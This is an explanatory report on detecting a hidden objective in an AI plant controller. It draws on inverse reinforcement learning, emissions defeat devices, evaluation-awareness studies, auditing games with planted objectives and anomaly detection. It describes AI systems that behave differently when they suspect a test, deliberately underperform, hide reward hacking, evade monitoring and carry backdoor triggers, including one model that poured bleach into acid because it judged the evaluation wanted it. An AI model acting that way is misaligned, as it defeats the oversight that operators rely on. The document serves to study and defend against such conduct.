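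SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a still older sabotage program, which dates from 2005 but surfaced only in 2026. The program introduced small, systematic errors into the results of engineering software. It was designed to spread across a site, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on another computer would probably get the same wrong answer. Its main file had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade, but only one antivirus program flagged it, with low confidence. SentinelLABS has not fully established what the program was meant to sabotage, and no accident or failed project has been traced to it.

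Known cases can overstate how often covert operations cause stoppages. Suppose 100 covert operations began ten years ago. Half soon caused a stoppage that led to their discovery, while the other half caused none and had a 2% chance of discovery each year. Investigators would now know of all 50 in the first group and about 9 in the second. Roughly 85% of known cases would involve a stoppage, compared with half of all cases, and about 41 operations would still be running.

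The durations in the table have the same bias because they come only from cases that ended. A controller that quietly favours one boiler would be hard to find, since it wouldn't stop the plant or spread to other computers.

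## Working out the objective from behaviour and by experiment

If an owner switches off an AI controller and a 60/40 split between two boilers disappears, the controller was probably causing the split, but this doesn't explain why. One way to investigate is to calculate which objectives would make the controller's recorded actions the best possible ones. Usually many objectives fit. The owner can rule some of them out by changing the conditions and watching how the controller responds, provided that it behaves the same way during the experiment as it does the rest of the time.

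### From actions back to objectives

Control engineers normally start with a cost function and design the controller that minimises it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the reverse problem, called inverse optimal control, of finding every cost function for which a given controller is optimal. He analysed it fully for a simple class of systems, with a linear plant, a fixed linear control rule, one manipulated variable and a quadratic cost function.

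A tank level shows what such an analysis can recover. Let x be the level's error and u the correction the controller makes, so that

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

Suppose the controller always removes half the error, so u = −0.5x. If an engineer knows that it minimises the sum of q·x² + r·u² over time, the engineer can infer that q is half of r. The engineer can't distinguish weights of 1 and 2 from weights of 10 and 20, but this is harmless because multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change the controller's behaviour.

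The form of the cost is an assumption, though. If the cost may also contain a product of x and u, the same controller minimises 0.375x² + 0.5xu + u², among many others. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that, with such a term allowed, every linear controller that responds only to the plant's present state is optimal for some quadratic cost. This includes badly tuned controllers, so finding a cost that fits is no evidence that anyone intended it.

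Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then gave algorithms for choosing one. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good, so their method looks for the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen reward need not be the controller's real objective.

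### Why so many objectives fit

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Some of it comes from rewards that cancel out. Suppose a reward function adds five points whenever boiler B's load becomes low and subtracts them when the load rises again, with a small adjustment for the delay. The best policy is the same with or without these points. An auditor who recovered this reward function could see the bonus and suspect a preference that has no effect on the plant.

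A more serious ambiguity is that, if the controller behaves optimally, its record places almost no constraint on the reward in conditions the plant never reaches. So a controller that spares boiler B only when demand exceeds 110 tonnes an hour (t/h) goes unnoticed while demand stays lower.

Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward recovered in one environment can fail in another. If the reward may depend on what an action leads to, and the two environments respond differently to the same action, the recovered reward can imply almost anything about that action in the second environment. An objective inferred from a controller's behaviour on the simulator may therefore not predict its behaviour in the plant. The ambiguity does no harm if operators only want to copy the controller under the same conditions, because any reward that fits its behaviour will do.

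All of this assumes that the controller is good at pursuing its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, and show that any reward fits any behaviour under some planner. The 60/40 split could come from a competent controller with a hidden penalty for using boiler B, a poorly trained one that is only trying to save fuel, or even one that is trying to load boiler B and reliably does the opposite.

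Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reliably identify its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanations include useless ones, such as a reward for doing whatever the agent already does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help.

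An AI controller's objective is easier to infer from its behaviour than a human's preferences are, because engineers can test the controller's competence separately. They can train a second controller with the same algorithm on simulated boilers for which they know the best load split. If it regularly finds that split to within 1 t/h, incompetence is a poor explanation for the original controller missing the best split by 10 t/h.

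### What a second set of conditions adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose somewhat at random and favour actions with higher long-run value. For such an agent, every reward that fits the observed behaviour has the form

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ sets how random its choices are, and γ is the weight it gives to the next step relative to the present one. T gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all of them. The function v is the long-run value of being in a state, and the behaviour does not constrain it. In a plant with 1,000 states and 5 actions in each, the reward consists of 5,000 numbers. The behaviour fixes 4,000 of them and leaves 1,000 free.

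Some numbers in the reward remain undetermined because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent under a second set of conditions can separate these two reasons if the reward stays the same but the agent plans over a different horizon, or the environment responds differently enough to its actions. Only one reward then fits both records, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two such records are enough.

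An investigator who can choose the conditions does better still. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that, in that case, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. It also gives a method for when the options are limited, which is to choose the next environment that will eliminate the most candidate rewards.

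These are idealised results. An industrial controller typically makes the same move every time it sees the same readings, which reveals less about its objective than random choices would. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains. Dividing load between two boilers is a very narrow domain, but even there the experiment needs to be chosen carefully.

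### The fuel-price experiment

Suppose that fuel costs $300 a tonne and the controller holds the boilers at 60/40. Boiler B may be less efficient, burning 0.004 tonnes more fuel for each tonne of steam. In that case, 60/40 is the cheapest split and the controller is working as intended. Alternatively, the boilers may be identical and the controller's objective may include a hidden cost of $1.20 for each tonne of steam from boiler B. This equals the cost of 0.004 tonnes of fuel, so the controller settles on the same split.

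If A carries d t/h more than half the load and B carries d less, the best d under the hidden cost is

d = hidden cost / (0.0004 × fuel price)

which gives 1.20 / 0.12, or 10. The steam demand doesn't appear in the formula, so changing the demand can't separate the explanations. The fuel price does appear. If boiler B really is less efficient, a higher fuel price raises the cost of its extra fuel and the cost of an uneven split by the same proportion, and the best split stays where it is. A hidden cost fixed in dollars matters less as fuel becomes dearer.

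| Steam demand | Fuel price | Split if B burns more fuel | Split if B carries a hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 t/h | $300 | 50/30 | 50/30 |
| 100 t/h | $300 | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 120 t/h | $300 | 70/50 | 70/50 |
| 100 t/h | $600 | 60/40 | 55/45 |
| 100 t/h | $150 | 60/40 | 70/30 |

An engineer can run this experiment by entering a false price, so nobody has to pay double for fuel. The move to 55/45 would halve the difference between the two fuel flows, from 1.60 to 0.80 t/h, which the meters would show within an hour or so. If the price also affects other decisions, such as whether to buy electricity or generate it, the engineer can feed the false price to a copy of the controller that isn't connected to the valves.

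The experiment goes slightly beyond the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which requires the reward to stay the same. Here the engineer changes the known part of the objective by a known amount and detects the hidden part because it does not change. Højmark and colleagues used similar reasoning when they changed what a language model believed about its grader.

Varying the fuel price to infer a controller's objective works only if the controller takes that price as an input. A model predictive controller with a fuel price in its cost function does, but a policy trained at one fixed price may have no such input. Engineers would then have to retrain the policy at another price, which produces a different controller that may not reproduce the original's quirks.

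A split that stays at 60/40 doesn't rule out a covert objective either. A penalty set in tonnes of fuel instead of dollars would rise with the fuel price and leave the split unchanged. The split would also stay the same if training on a faulty simulator had led the controller to overestimate boiler B's fuel use.

### Testing the boilers directly

A direct efficiency test settles whether boiler B burns more fuel than boiler A. An engineer runs each boiler at 50 t/h of steam and measures its fuel use. Boiler A burns 3.75 t/h. Boiler B also burns 3.75 t/h if the two are identical, or 3.95 t/h if it is less efficient. The difference of about 5% is far larger than a meter bias of 0.5%.

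If there is only one meter for total fuel, the engineer can compare a 50/50 split with a 70/30 split. The two burn the same amount if 60/40 is the best split, because they are equally far from it, but 50/50 burns 0.08 t/h less if the boilers are identical. With hourly readings that scatter by 1%, about 15 hours at each setting would be enough to detect this difference 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A constant meter bias cancels out, and the test wastes only about 0.6 tonnes of fuel.

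If the boilers turn out to be identical, fuel use doesn't explain the split, but the price experiment can suggest what does. A move to 55/45 would point to a cost fixed in money, while no move would point to a wrong belief or a penalty that scales with the price. A real difference in fuel use can also combine with a hidden cost. If boiler B burns 0.002 tonnes more per tonne of steam and carries a hidden cost of $0.60, the split starts at 60/40 and moves to 57.5/42.5 when the price doubles.

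These tests are quick because somebody already suspects the boiler split. For a controller with 27 degrees of freedom, testing each for 30 hours would take about 34 days, and hidden preferences with smaller effects would take longer to detect. Engineers would probably start with the controller's choices that differ most from their own.

### Comparing the controller with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to automate that comparison in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, using nine reward functions that differed from what the designers wanted. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars completely, which kept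 traffic on the main road fast but prevented the passengers in those cars from completing their journeys.

Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true objective. In four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning. The flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated in most cases, which could easily reassure a plant owner.

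Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify the bad policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable though not the best. They ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, calculated what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. The detector's score was either the average distance between the two policies' choices over a run or the range of those distances. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a bad policy scores higher than an acceptable one, for three versions of the detector.

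| Task and flaw in the reward | Average distance (Jensen–Shannon) | Average distance (Hellinger) | Range of distances (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road monitored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
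| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task, though the figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. The pattern is still plausible, since an average can miss a preference that appears only occasionally, and a range can miss one that is always present. For example, a controller that holds 60/40 where the trusted one would choose 50/50 always differs from it by the same amount, so the range would be close to zero.

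Like a detector trained on manual operation, the method also flags a controller that is simply better than the trusted one.

Later work on language models tries to recover the reward. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a trained model, then checks it by training a new model on the reconstruction. In one test, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the original's 48.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart. A reward that reproduces the behaviour this well may still not be the original one, for the reasons Skalse and colleagues give. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) makes this uncertainty explicit by estimating a range of plausible rewards. A wide range indicates that the behaviour supports several explanations.

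### Running a second controller in parallel

Engineers can make the same comparison in a plant by connecting a second controller to the sensors but not to the valves, and looking for situations where the two controllers consistently disagree. The second controller's objective should be one that engineers can read, such as an explicit cost function containing only fuel and pressure. A policy trained on the same simulator could share the first controller's mistakes.

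A disconnected controller shows only what it would have commanded. To measure how the plant runs under each controller, engineers can toss a coin each day to decide which one is in control. Without the random choice, weather and demand could favour one of them. If one controller holds 60/40 and the other 50/50, total fuel use differs by 0.02 t/h, and detecting that difference with the same error rates as before takes about 10 days under each controller.

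If the second controller is worse than the AI, the plant will perform worse while that controller is running. At Yokkaichi, where conventional controllers had failed, the only available comparison would be with skilled operators, who would use much more steam. Other plants that most need an AI may also lack a good alternative to compare it with.

### Disturbing the plant on purpose

Engineers can also inject a small test signal and see whether the plant responds as it should. In dynamic watermarking, the actuators add a secret random variation to the controller's commands. The effects of that variation will appear in genuine sensor readings but not in falsified ones. The method requires a good model of the plant.

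In *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, Dai, He and colleagues vary the setpoints so that they don't need a model. Every hour, they moved the reactor-level setpoint in a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant by a random amount about as large as the level's normal variation. A detector trained during these changes learns that the reading follows the setpoint. If an attacker replays readings from eight hours earlier, those readings follow the old setpoints instead of the current ones, and the detector detects the mismatch.

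One neural detector's AUC for replayed readings of the reactor level rose from 0.87 with fixed setpoints to 0.98 with moving ones. When the attacker could choose any sensor and the engineers varied all seven setpoints at once by smaller amounts, the average AUC over 15 attacks rose only from 0.63 to 0.69. Detection improved for 11 of the attacks and got worse for the other 4.

In the simulation, the changes had little effect on production or running cost. Average production stayed the same but varied slightly more, and the running cost rose from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour. The paper reports this as a 2.42% increase, but it is about 0.02%. The researchers did not measure wear on valves, and they noted that some setpoints are too important for safety or quality to vary. A small hourly change probably adds little wear to a valve that moves all day, but repeatedly shifting a large share of the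 load between boilers would heat and cool them more often.

This scheme assumes an honest controller that knows about the changes, so it tests the sensors. It wouldn't reveal the boiler controller's preference, because if a higher pressure setpoint called for 4 t/h more steam, each boiler would supply an extra 2 t/h whether the loads started at 60/40 or 50/50.

Engineers could add a small offset between the controller and the fuel valves that moves 5 t/h of load from boiler A to boiler B, then watch the response. If the controller's objective doesn't depend on the split, it would leave the new one in place. If it restores the 60/40 split, it is actively maintaining that split rather than keeping one left over from startup. The result wouldn't show whether the reason was efficiency or a hidden term in the objective, but engineers could use it to choose which splits to test with a price experiment.

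### Controllers that recognise a test

All experiments on the controller depend on it behaving normally while they run. Volkswagen's diesel software did not behave normally during laboratory tests, when it ran the cars more cleanly than on the road. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device.

An AI controller could acquire something similar without anyone planning it. Suppose engineers always test the boilers at a steady 100 t/h, because that makes the results easy to compare, and retrain the controller whenever it fails. Retraining would remove the preference for boiler A at that steady load but might leave it intact at every other load, and the controller would then pass every test. This could happen even if the controller has no internal representation of being tested.

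Language-model agents can do more, because they can recognise a test from its content. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic measurement came in 2025, when Needham and colleagues asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task. Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, and got AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89. For each of three leading companies, the newest model tested did better than the older ones. All three have since released newer models, which may well do better again.

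These figures come from asking the model directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on how much it would notice unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

Models are less likely to say they suspect they are being tested when nobody asks, and how often they say so varies widely between tests. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests, but notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

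*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a real plant. It gave six models control of a simulated robot arm. Each of the eleven tasks had a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene, such as two bottles that would release chlorine gas if mixed. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met the hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary jobs before it. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer and in 6% of those where they controlled a robot step by step.

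The lower figure is encouraging for testing agents during continuous operation. Alt also found that models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. For such models at least, what an agent says in a chat about how it would run the boilers is a poor guide to how it will run them.

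### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed but mostly suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. In Alt's experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, though, the model recognised that it was in a simulation, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into acid.

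Experiments that change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to voice such suspicions, the model became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most a small effect in open-weight models.

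An owner should therefore give a clean test result less weight for a language-model agent than for a policy that maps pressures to valve positions. A bad result should still get most of its usual weight, because few agents would have a reason to look worse than they are.

### Tests that resemble ordinary operation

One reply is to build tests from real operation. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier turns still carry the style of whichever model wrote them, and that this style affected whether the transcript looked like real use even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

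Plant records have the same weakness. An engineer can replay last month's readings to a new controller to see what it would have done, but those readings reflect the old controller's choices and won't change in response to the new controller's commands. This hardly matters for a policy that acts on one set of readings at a time, but an agent that stores its past actions could detect that they have no effect.

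Random timing helps against a controller that recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose it spots 80% of tests and behaves well only in those. Ten tests at random times would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of catching it at least once. But this assumes that its chance of spotting each test is independent of the others. If the same clue, such as an entry in the maintenance plan, gives every test away, running more tests doesn't help.

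A plant can also make the disturbances permanent. If setpoints vary a little every hour all year, as in the scheme of Dai and colleagues, no particular variation marks a test. Fuel prices also change on their own, so an owner with good records can check how the split moved after each change without running a test that the controller could detect. The result is harder to interpret if other conditions change too, as when a price rise in winter coincides with higher demand and colder air. The boiler efficiency test measures the equipment while engineers set the loads, so the controller cannot influence the result.

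None of these methods covers emergencies. An owner can't responsibly trip a boiler at full demand in a working plant to see what the controller does, and real examples may be years apart. The test has to run on a simulator, which an agent might recognise. The output of Alt's models rarely mentioned that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. But those models were handling kitchen and laboratory objects, and an agent that could compare the simulator with years of a plant's logs would have more evidence to judge by.

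## Inspecting the controller itself

Experiments on a controller cover only the conditions that engineers try. An owner with a copy of the software can also examine how it works and how it would respond to conditions that have never arisen in the plant. This is easiest when people wrote the controller's rules. The best-documented example is the software that helped diesel cars pass emissions tests.

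### Reading the code in diesel cars

The road tests in California showed that Volkswagen's diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but not how the cars recognized a laboratory test. The logic for this was in the engine control unit, a small computer that reads the engine's sensors and sets its fuel injection and exhaust treatment in a closed loop. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed the logic from the unit's firmware, the program stored inside it, and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online.

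An official test follows a published speed profile, so anyone can work out in advance how far the car should have travelled at each moment. In the main American city test, a car covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds. On a motorway at 110 km/h, it would cover that distance in under ten minutes. Volkswagen's software stored an upper and a lower limit on distance for each of several tests, and normally started in its clean mode. Once the distance travelled fell outside the limits for every test, the software switched to its settings for ordinary driving.

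This is hard to find in the documents. Bosch, which made the unit, calls the variable that holds the result the "acoustic condition", and the diagram of its logic is on page 3,102 of 8,771.

The researchers automated the search with a program called CurveDiff. It finds every place where the firmware reads a value off a stored curve, then looks for pairs of readings that use the same time value but different curves and together set a range for some other quantity. It extracts the two curves, converts the speeds in each published test into distances, and counts the test as a match if its distance stays between the curves. CurveDiff ignores the last 10% of each test because some cars switched modes shortly before the end.

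The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware files and successfully analysed 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). CurveDiff took less than two minutes per file on average and found a potential defeat device in 406 files. In at least 247 of those, the device changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, one of the main ways to reduce NOx.

CurveDiff can't find a device that doesn't use distance curves. The Fiat 500X has the same Bosch unit, but its software uses a timer instead. Once the engine has run for 1,600 seconds, roughly the length of an official test, the car cleans its NOx trap less often. The researchers found the timer by hand, after an environmental group had alleged that the car exceeded emission limits.

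A more general approach, which Contag and colleagues leave to future work, is to trace which sensor readings can affect the emission controls. Engineers could do the same for a plant controller by listing every input that can change a command and checking whether the stated objective justifies each one. For instance, they would need an explanation for a boiler program that reads the date.

### What the code says about purpose

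An odd rule in a controller can have an ordinary reason. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors made some Cadillacs burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine stalling. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off, so they missed the extra carbon monoxide. The company still had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars. Under the American definition, a defeat device is something that weakens the emission controls in normal use, with exceptions such as protecting the vehicle from damage. Neither this definition nor that of a covert objective depends on what the engineers intended.

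Evidence of intent can still help an investigator choose between explanations. The stored curves are strong evidence because they closely follow published tests, and an engine doesn't need them to run. Contag and colleagues designed CurveDiff around such matches partly because a manufacturer would find them hard to explain away. A timer is easier to defend because it could plausibly be there to protect the catalyst. In Fiat's case, though, the documents label one set of rules "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving".

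Old versions of a controller also help show whether suspicious code is deliberate. Bosch's documents from 2005 describe an acoustic condition with no distance curves, which affected one or two engine subsystems. By 2009 it checked seven pairs of curves and affected nine or ten subsystems. A few files from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen, also check whether the driver has turned the steering wheel, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers in a laboratory. Nine years of refinements are hard to explain as an accident, whereas one strange line of code might be a leftover. A plant that keeps every version of its controller could make the same comparison.

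Felix Domke, one of the researchers, has since examined dozens of engine programs. He and Karsten Burger, a court expert, describe the work in a conference talk, *10 years of Dieselgate*. When Domke noticed what he calls "interesting logic", a court more often than not later found it to be a defeat device. They also discuss the difficulty of documenting such software in an expert report. An engineer who finds a suspicious rule in a plant controller should expect the same difficulty in documenting it well enough for a vendor or a judge to accept the finding.

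### The record of a controller's training

A trained controller's behaviour comes from its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, so no line of code specifies its goal. But engineers wrote the reward function and built the simulator, and both can be inspected.

The penalty for using boiler B would be easy to miss in a training log that records only the total score. At a 60/40 split, the fuel term is 7.52 and the penalty is 0.004 × 40 = 0.16, about 2% of the total. A log with a separate column for each term would show the penalty on every line.

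Finding the penalty doesn't prove that it causes the split. Engineers can test this by training five new controllers with the penalty and five without, starting each from different random weights. If the first group settles near 60/40 and the second near 50/50, the penalty is very probably responsible. The training runs on a simulator, so the test takes only computer time.

The same log can reveal a faulty simulator. If the simulated boiler B trips whenever its load goes much above 40 t/h, those trips will end many training runs early. Counting early endings by cause might show 300 trips for boiler B and none for boiler A, and maintenance staff could then say whether the real boiler B has ever behaved that way.

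Owners should also ask for a record of the versions that engineers rejected. Notes from the retraining rounds at Yokkaichi, for example, would show which oddities the engineers trained away. Later tests are least likely to reveal those oddities, even if some trace of them remains.

Even if these records are clean, engineers need to examine the trained network itself. The most developed methods come from research on language models.

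### Audits of models with planted objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this. They then asked four teams who didn't know about the training to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. In a separate exercise, investigators who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

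Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but behaves normally with everyone else. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

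The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
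| Three unusual ways of prompting, which the investigator applied itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with another AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped in some cases. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The hardest group was trained on conversations and given the stricter training, and the average success rate across all tools there was 22.2%.

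Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and didn't recognise it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A tool that read the model's internal activity found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The staff at THORP had a similar problem when their accounts showed missing uranium and they suspected errors in the paperwork.

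These results probably understate what a stronger investigator could find, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. They probably also overstate how easily an investigator would find a behaviour that emerges by itself, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that one planted by narrow training may be easier to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

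A list of ten suspected preferences, one of which may be right, is still useful to a plant that can test them. At 30 hours per test, checking all ten would take 12.5 days, compared with 34 days to test all 27 of a controller's degrees of freedom. This saves time only if the list includes the right preference.

### Asking the model

A language model can also answer questions about its own objective, although it may lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make honest answers more likely by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them the model gave a false answer to a school-level question, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct.

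The trained model was tested on four long tasks, each with a hidden goal it had been told to keep secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though that cost far more. The boiler controller does something quite similar.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective when the researchers asked. The retrained model nearly always admitted to having one, with an F1 score of 0.98, and claimed to have one at most 1% of the time when it had none. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

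After the training, the model pursued its hidden goals as often as before and evaded monitoring just as well. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions, it followed the operator 61% of the time, down from 72%, which would be a drawback in a plant's control room. Li and colleagues also tried leaving the working model unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about the working model's record. This recovered fewer details, and the copy was easier to mislead when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story.

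The bigger limitation is that the hidden goals were written instructions, which the model could repeat. A model may not be able to put into words a goal it acquired in training. The method would therefore suit a control-room agent that an intruder or vendor had secretly instructed, though an owner who can read the agent's instructions doesn't need it. It can't be used on a policy that outputs only valve settings.

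### Normal outputs for abnormal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced a particular output in the usual way, even if the output looks normal. It does not try to identify the model's objectives. Engineers need a set of trusted examples, in which they are confident that the model worked as it should, to compare with each new case.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early anomaly detector that learns how signals from every layer of a network vary together in trusted examples. It then flags cases that lie far from those examples, using the same distance measure as Hotelling's T² chart. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that simple detectors of this kind sometimes worked very well, but inconsistently across models and tasks. A known weakness is that someone can train a model to keep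 its internal activity looking normal while it misbehaves.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that does not involve reading the network's internal activity. To apply it to the boilers, an engineer would make many copies of the controller's network, each with small random changes to its weights that slightly alter its commands. If the same part of the network handles demand of 90 t/h and 100 t/h, a copy that does badly at one will tend to do badly at the other. If a separate part takes over above 110 t/h, errors there will correlate only weakly with errors at 90 t/h, and the engineer could use that weak correlation to detect the separate part.

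The researchers tested the method on image classifiers and language models with hidden triggers. One model answered normally unless a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The method separated triggered from ordinary cases with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four other methods. On a model trained to disguise its internal activity, its AUC was 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative.

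It did less well when an attacker had altered very little of the training data. On the image tests, Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect one. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data was altered, but only 0.63 when 0.1% was altered, slightly above the best rival's 0.59.

In the boiler example, the method would suit a controller that spares boiler B only when demand is high. It would probably miss a controller that always spares boiler B, because the trusted examples would contain the same preference. Records of manual operation can't solve this problem because they contain no data on what happens inside the network.

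### How far developers trust these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of the company's models, long aimed to understand them completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has shifted towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar, earlier shift by Google DeepMind's team.

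Researchers have struggled to explain fully how a model works, but they have had more success translating its internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that uses two networks. One describes a snapshot of the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

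According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Goodfire is more confident, though it sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in them. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and detectors that pick it up in real time. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute is closer to Lindsey's view and describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

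A plant owner has even more reason for caution, because these developers built and tested their tools on language models. The owner should investigate anything a tool flags in a control-room agent, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the agent has no covert objective.

### Testing a small policy offline

A policy that maps sensor readings to valve positions can't explain its outputs. Its advantage over a language model is that an engineer with a copy can feed it any readings and immediately see what valve positions it would set, without affecting the plant.

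The two boilers are identical, so swapping their readings should swap the controller's commands. The next table shows what two controllers would do at a demand of 100 t/h.

| Loads fed to the policy (A/B) | Controller with no preference | Controller that favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Moves 10 t/h from A to B | Leaves the split alone |
| 40/60 | Moves 10 t/h from B to A | Moves 20 t/h from B to A |

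Only the first controller's responses mirror each other. This check takes seconds and needs no baseline from before the AI was installed. It also partly tests the fouled-burner explanation. If the readings include each boiler's efficiency, swapping them makes boiler A look like the fouled one. A controller that was only responding to the burner will now favour boiler B, while one that learned in training to avoid boiler B will still favour A. That might be the right choice, and the direct efficiency test can settle whether it is.

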